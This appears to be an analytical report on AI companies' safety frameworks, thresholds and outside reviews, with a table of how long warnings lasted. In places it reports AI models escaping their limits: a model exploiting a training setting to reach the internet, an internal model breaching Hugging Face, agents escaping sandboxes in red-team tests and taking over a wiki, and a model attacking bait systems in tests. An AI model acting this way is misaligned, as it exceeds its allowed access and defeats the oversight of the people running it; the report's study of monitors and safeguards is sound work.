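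The new monitoring inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more thorough checks. It uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, an alert like the one on 27 June could have stopped the run if the monitor had ranked it that serious.

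OpenAI also decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Most of the document dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were now reaching levels that had once been hypothetical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company promised to involve outside organisations. But it had dissolved its preparedness team in July, as The Next Web points out, so the people who maintained the old framework may not write the new one.

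In OpenAI's own tests, Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company put both models in a simulation of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with bait to tempt them to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although a model that avoided the bait only because it recognised the trap would get the same score.

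On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, one of OpenAI's advanced models exploited a wrong setting during training and reached the internet. OpenAI suspended training for the rest of the month. In October it announced that it would train its most advanced models using stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports. Before the change, it had asked groups of agents to try to escape their sandboxes, and they found a series of weaknesses. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models two weeks earlier.

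The new safeguards had failed to prevent another escape, but OpenAI responded much faster than in the spring, when it let runs continue for weeks after the first signs. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and release. These stages include the one at which the July breach occurred.

### How long the warnings lasted

The table gives the time from the first public warning to the developer's decision. For the breach, which had no public warning, the time starts on the day an internal team noticed something wrong.

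| Case | First warning | Later decision or event | Time between them | Safeguards ready? | Did the rules or tests change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | Forecast, February 2025 | ASL-3 as a precaution, May 2025 | About 3 months | Yes | Security standard narrowed eight days before release |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | "Close" to High, February 2025 | High as a precaution, July 2025 | About 5 months | Yes | New framework in April 2025 |
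| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber | Alert, June 2025 | Successors still below the critical level, February 2026 | At least 8 months | In preparation | Narrower definitions and harder tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, CBRN | Alert, August 2025 | Successor still below the critical level, November 2025 | At least 3 months | Extra safeguards at release | Narrower definitions |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | Planning for High, December 2025 | High as a precaution, February 2026 | About 2 months | Disputed | None known |
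| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Harder to rule out, February 2026 | Threshold met for expected models, November 2026 | About 9 months | Unclear | New definition |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber | "Cannot rule out", August 2026 | Critical, September 2026 | 25 days | No, so OpenAI paused some work | None before the rating |
| Internal model, Hugging Face | Disallowed internet access, late May 2026 | Breach, 11 July 2026 | About 46 days | No | No published rating |

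Developers got the most useful notice from forecasts that a future model would need safeguards. By the time they said they couldn't rule out that an existing model had crossed a threshold, the safeguards already needed to be in place. In five of the eight cases, the developer also changed a definition, a standard or a test before the outcome. Companies often revise their safety policies, so these changes aren't evidence of bad faith. But a long gap between an alarm and a model crossing the threshold may partly reflect changes to the threshold.

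These cases show that alarms can lead a company to spend money, restrict a product and delay a release, but we can't tell from them how often the system fails. The table includes seven alarms that developers announced themselves, and no catastrophe followed any of them. Even if those seven were a random sample, the true rate of catastrophe after such alarms could be as high as 35%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

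The known cases aren't a random sample, because the developers mostly chose what to report. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) lists incidents that OpenAI acknowledged only after others had made them public. In one, its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and officials who knew about it decided not to disclose it. OpenAI said this was not a security incident, and it has since begun to publish regular reports on misbehaviour. Even those reports would not include a model that passed a threshold unnoticed. Hugging Face's staff found the July intrusion themselves and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected the activity through which it found the same breach.

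## How outside reviewers judge the thresholds

Developers choose most of what they disclose about their early-warning evaluations, so outsiders usually have to judge a threshold from the published framework. Some reviewers start from how much risk society should tolerate. Others look for gaps in the wording or score the framework against a checklist. Reviewers using different methods can reach different verdicts on the same company.

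### Starting from a yearly probability

Reviewers can judge whether a threshold is too high by asking how much risk a model could pose before reaching it. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, did this for Anthropic's first policy in *Responsible Scaling*. They compared the policy with UK government guidance. They called the policy a commendable first step but thought its thresholds were vague and probably too high.

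Anderson-Samways and colleagues based their suggested thresholds for Anthropic on limits for "societal risk", which regulators use for accidents that kill many people at once. In a 2016 survey of several countries and industries, the highest tolerated chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion. Regulators often set a second, "broadly acceptable" level about 100 times lower. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggest putting the ASL-4 threshold in the survey's range and the ASL-3 threshold 100 times lower.

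Taking their most permissive figure, a model would need ASL-4 safeguards if, without any safeguards, it added more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of such an event. It would need ASL-3 safeguards at 1 in 1 million. A model that added a risk of 1 in 50,000 would therefore need ASL-3 but not ASL-4. The limits should also fall in proportion as the number of deaths rises:

| Deaths in one event | ASL-4 threshold (chance per year) | ASL-3 threshold (chance per year) |
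|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The lower threshold also gives early warning of the higher one. If the risk from new models rose tenfold a year, a 100-fold gap between the two thresholds would give the developer two years' warning.

Anthropic's provisional ASL-4 threshold was much higher. It applied once AI became the primary source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that AI posed as much risk as all other sources combined. They cite an estimate that the non-AI risk of a biological weapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people is above 1% a year, or 100 times their most permissive limit.

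A relative threshold also moves when the non-AI risk changes. If advances in biotechnology raised that risk to 10% a year, AI could add another 10% before ASL-4 applied. If governments reduced it, a model could cross the threshold without becoming any more dangerous. A company could choose whichever estimate of the non-AI risk suited it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues therefore want developers to state the absolute risk that AI adds.

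The factor of 100 depends on a single estimate from 2017, although Anthropic's threshold would still be ten times too high by this standard if the true figure were 0.1%. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each company or to the whole industry. If each of the twelve developers with a framework reached its own limit of 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 1 in 830. Anderson-Samways and colleagues want a government or industry body to set the standard eventually, and that body could divide a total limit among the companies.

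It is also hard to test whether a model meets the limit. In the earlier invented example, a limit of 1 in 1,000 allowed a model to raise a group's chance of getting the knowledge for an attack by 2 percentage points, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow only 0.2 points. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 6.8% in a laboratory trial would require about 245,000 people in each group, compared with fewer than 80 in the trial of mid-2025 models.

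Developers can reasonably reply that such numbers would be falsely precise. Google comes close to this argument when it says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its sixfold buffer. Anderson-Samways and colleagues accept that very low probabilities are hard to measure, and would use qualitative thresholds alongside numerical ones.

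The reply is a good reason not to make 1 in 10,000 the pass mark for a test. It is a weaker reason not to publish an estimate with a wide range, because outsiders can find mistakes in a published number. Because Anthropic published the fivefold limit for its uplift trial, critics were able to point out that the limit was probably impossible to reach.

### Gaps in the wording

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has criticised both Google's and OpenAI's frameworks, judges thresholds mostly by their wording. He thought that six of the seven critical levels in Google's first framework, from May 2024, described abilities that would be a very big deal in ordinary terms. He did not conclude that the levels were too high, because a high threshold can be acceptable if the developer already has strong safeguards below it, and Google had not yet tied particular safeguards to particular levels. Google had also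 described many aims without using the word "commit".

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers each High threshold in the 2025 edition separately. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The paper does not consider this threshold too high, because it sees no cause for worry in this category from models below that level.

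The biological threshold concerns a model that enables novices to create known threats, but its wording is unclear about how many of them must succeed. It could be 0.01% or all of them, which would mean one success or 10,000 if 10,000 people tried. Karnofsky's proposed tripwire avoids this problem by specifying the attacker's budget, a period of six months and a 10% chance of success.

Stein-Perlman's main concern is the cyber threshold, which requires the model to automate attacks or the discovery of software flaws. A model could make human hackers much more productive while still needing them for some steps, so it might be dangerous without meeting the definition. But OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, so vague wording can also allow a company to act early.

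He also noticed that a High cyber rating might require protection against a misaligned model only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about this ambiguity. Reviewers who read closely can therefore find real problems before a company has to apply its rule.

Stein-Perlman's most relevant criticism is that OpenAI lacks a safety buffer. OpenAI calls any single test result a lower bound on what a model can do, but a developer needs an upper bound to rule out danger. It can get one by adding a cautious estimate of what better elicitation and tests would find. If a model scores 60 and the developer thinks better methods could add 15 points, the developer should treat the score as 75. Stein-Perlman would rather have such a buffer than squeeze all the testing into the period before release, because OpenAI has rushed its tests in the past to avoid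 a delay.

A weakness of this method is that the verdicts come from one reader, who openly distrusts OpenAI and calls his overall view tentative. He doesn't estimate how much harm a model just below each threshold could do. Readers can easily check his complaint about the missing number in the biological threshold, but his view that the self-improvement threshold is low enough is much harder to check.

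### Marks for a framework

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, tried to make such judgements more systematic. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to guide the graders. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check.

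One indicator in Alaga and colleagues' grading criteria is whether a framework has adequate safety margins. A company can create a margin by adding safeguards before it needs them, which is the purpose of the safety buffer, or by adding stronger safeguards than it needs. Alaga and colleagues warn that the downsides of extra caution can outweigh the reduction in risk, and ask graders to take this into account. They did not grade any real framework, and they accept that the criteria depend heavily on judgement.

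SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, published scores in 2024 based on everything the companies had made public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) considered only the companies' safety frameworks, and scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their rivals. This is less true of thresholds, which Stelling and colleagues marked under risk analysis and evaluation. There, even the best practices combined would earn only 39%. The companies lost marks for several reasons:

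- None stated the risk it would accept as a severity combined with a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but not how likely such harm may be.
- Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, many of them because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without an amount.
- Ten scored 10% or less for tracking risks outside the model, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation.
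- None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.
- None showed in advance that meeting its safeguard standards would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

Google responds to demands for stricter rules by arguing that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation". This is reasonable, because false alarms have real drawbacks. But outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard is proportionate unless they know how large Google thinks the risk is and how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues gave Google a score of 10% for its description of acceptable risk, because the description referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

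Cohere goes further and sets no threshold for the risk of autonomous, self-replicating AI because it considers the research immature.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can therefore score well for a clear threshold that is far too high. For example, xAI received half marks for describing the harm it would not accept from misuse, which it put at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It could presumably have received the same marks for a figure ten times higher. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third, and they publish the reasons for every score so that readers can check for bias.

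Outside reviewers also found that xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in an early draft of its framework. The company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework came out the next month. xAI gave up a commitment that would have been inconvenient to keep, though this does not prove that it removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

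### Grades after Anthropic's rewrite

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives each company an overall grade and a separate grade for its safety framework. It uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it covers the first months of version 3 of Anthropic's framework. Stelling and colleagues graded the earlier version 2.2.

| Company | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) | Score for risk analysis and evaluation (Stelling and colleagues) | Grade for safety framework (Future of Life Institute) |
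|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D |

Anthropic leads both overall rankings, but in the column that includes thresholds it is only level with Google and xAI. It came first in Stelling and colleagues' study mainly because of its internal governance and safeguards. Google and Meta swap places between the two rankings. Stelling and colleagues explain that Google relies more on discretionary phrases, while Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail. They also measured companies against industries with decades of experience, which helps explain why the same company can get a B- from one reviewer and 34% from another.

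According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Even so, Anthropic's overall grade was unchanged from the previous edition, at C+. Frameworks account for only 4 of the index's 37 indicators, so a company can abandon an important promise without much effect on its grade.

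Stelling and colleagues have not scored the new policy, but their method suggests it would lose marks for testing frequency and for its commitment to pause. Anthropic got 100% for how often it promised to test because it was the only company to specify both a time interval and an increase in compute, but version 3.4 has no compute rule. Its commitment to pause got half marks and now applies in only two competitive situations. The new policy might gain marks elsewhere, such as for requiring outsiders to review some of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

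The rubric by Alaga and colleagues shows why opinions about the rewrite can differ. It gives credit both for promises that a company can realistically keep and for promises that would reduce the risk. Anthropic's new promise to pause may be easier to keep than the old one, but it would do less to reduce the risk.

Anthropic argues in its defence that one company acting alone achieves little. Google likewise writes that some of its safeguards will reduce the risk to society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones. This is often true for misuse. If five public models are equally capable but only four have good filters, an attacker can use the fifth.

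The argument about competition is much weaker for harm that starts inside a company. OpenAI could have prevented the July breach of Hugging Face by isolating its tests properly, whatever its rivals did. A company can also publish the size of its buffer or test on a fixed schedule without waiting for anyone else. These measures are far less burdensome than a pause, so competition does not explain why so few developers have taken them.

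### Six tests for a threshold

The criticisms suggest six questions to ask about any threshold:

1. Can anyone measure whether a model has reached it?
2. Is it tied to an estimate of harm?
3. Does anything trigger below it?
4. Has the developer fixed its response in advance?
5. Can the developer move the threshold alone?
6. Does anyone outside the company check?

Google's first level for accelerating machine-learning research does badly on most of them. A model reaches this level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that AI progress is substantially faster than in the past. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for CBRN weapons, as it stood in May 2025, does better:

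| Test | Google's acceleration level (April 2026) | Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for CBRN weapons (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable? | Only after progress has sped up, and "substantially" has no number | Partly, with exams and an uplift trial |
| Tied to an estimate of harm? | No | To a type of harm, but not to a probability |
| Anything below it? | An alert threshold, with no published details | Yes, because Anthropic had to add safeguards if it could not rule the threshold out |
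| Response fixed? | A recommended security level, with other safeguards decided later | Mostly, as a package of safeguards described in outline |
| Can the developer move it alone? | Yes | Yes, though the board had to approve |
| Outside check? | At Google's discretion | A yearly review, but only of whether Anthropic followed its procedures |

The main problem with Google's level is that Google may confirm it too late. Suppose that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year and a new model doubles the rate of progress. Effective compute would then grow sixfold in 4.7 months. If Google needs longer than that to establish that progress has sped up, effective compute will have grown by more than Anthropic's original sixfold buffer before Google confirms that the threshold has been reached.

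The wording also defines the level by what people have done with a model instead of what the model can do. If somebody stole a powerful model on the day it finished training, it would not yet have reached the level, because nobody would have used it to accelerate anything. Yet Google recommends stronger security at this level because a thief could use the model to build more powerful ones.

Measuring results in this way makes some sense, because a company can see whether its own research is speeding up even if benchmarks miss much of what a model can do. Google also has an alert threshold, which could rely on forecasts or expert opinion. But the alert then has to provide all of the early warning, and Google does not publish what would trigger it.

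Adding a number to a threshold would help only with the first test. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires progress equivalent to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders could check this more easily than a word like "substantially". But if effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, three months of progress at five times the usual speed would multiply it by about 18.

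A better definition would describe what a model could do if the company used it fully. Google already does this for its next level, which applies to a model that "can fully automate" the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities.

Anthropic's threshold did better mainly because the company had to act under uncertainty, as it did with Claude Opus 4. The threshold did worst on the fifth test, because Anthropic could relax the security standard shortly before that model's release and later replace the whole design.

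Only the second test, the link to harm, checks whether a threshold is too high or too low, so a threshold could pass the other five and still be at the wrong level. Neither company's threshold fully passes the second test.

### Where reviewers disagree, and what they cannot see

Reviewers disagree most clearly about promises that depend on competitors. Stein-Perlman welcomed OpenAI's clause allowing weaker safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous system, largely because OpenAI promised to acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses tie safety to industry practice and could let standards fall everywhere. Anderson-Samways and colleagues' preference for absolute risk supports this objection.

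Reviewers also differ over discretion. Stelling and colleagues give lower scores for phrases such as "we may consider", because outsiders can't predict what the company will do. But they accept that regular outside audits could make up for a lack of firm promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less, even though firmer promises would help their scores.

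A score based on documents doesn't measure whether the company keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate one that promises a lot and does not follow through. They cite Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card (a published report on the model) despite promising to share its test results.

The Future of Life Institute looks at companies' conduct as well as their documents, and its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between what companies published and what they did. The institute's assessments still depend on what reviewers can learn from outside the companies, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

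OpenAI's framework had the second-highest score in Stelling and colleagues' study, but no one could have predicted from that score that on-call staff would let a suspicious cyber test continue in June 2026. Reviewers need access to internal records and staff to find such failures, which is why Alaga and colleagues include audits among the ways to apply their rubric. An auditor with that access could compare what the company did after an alert with what its framework required.
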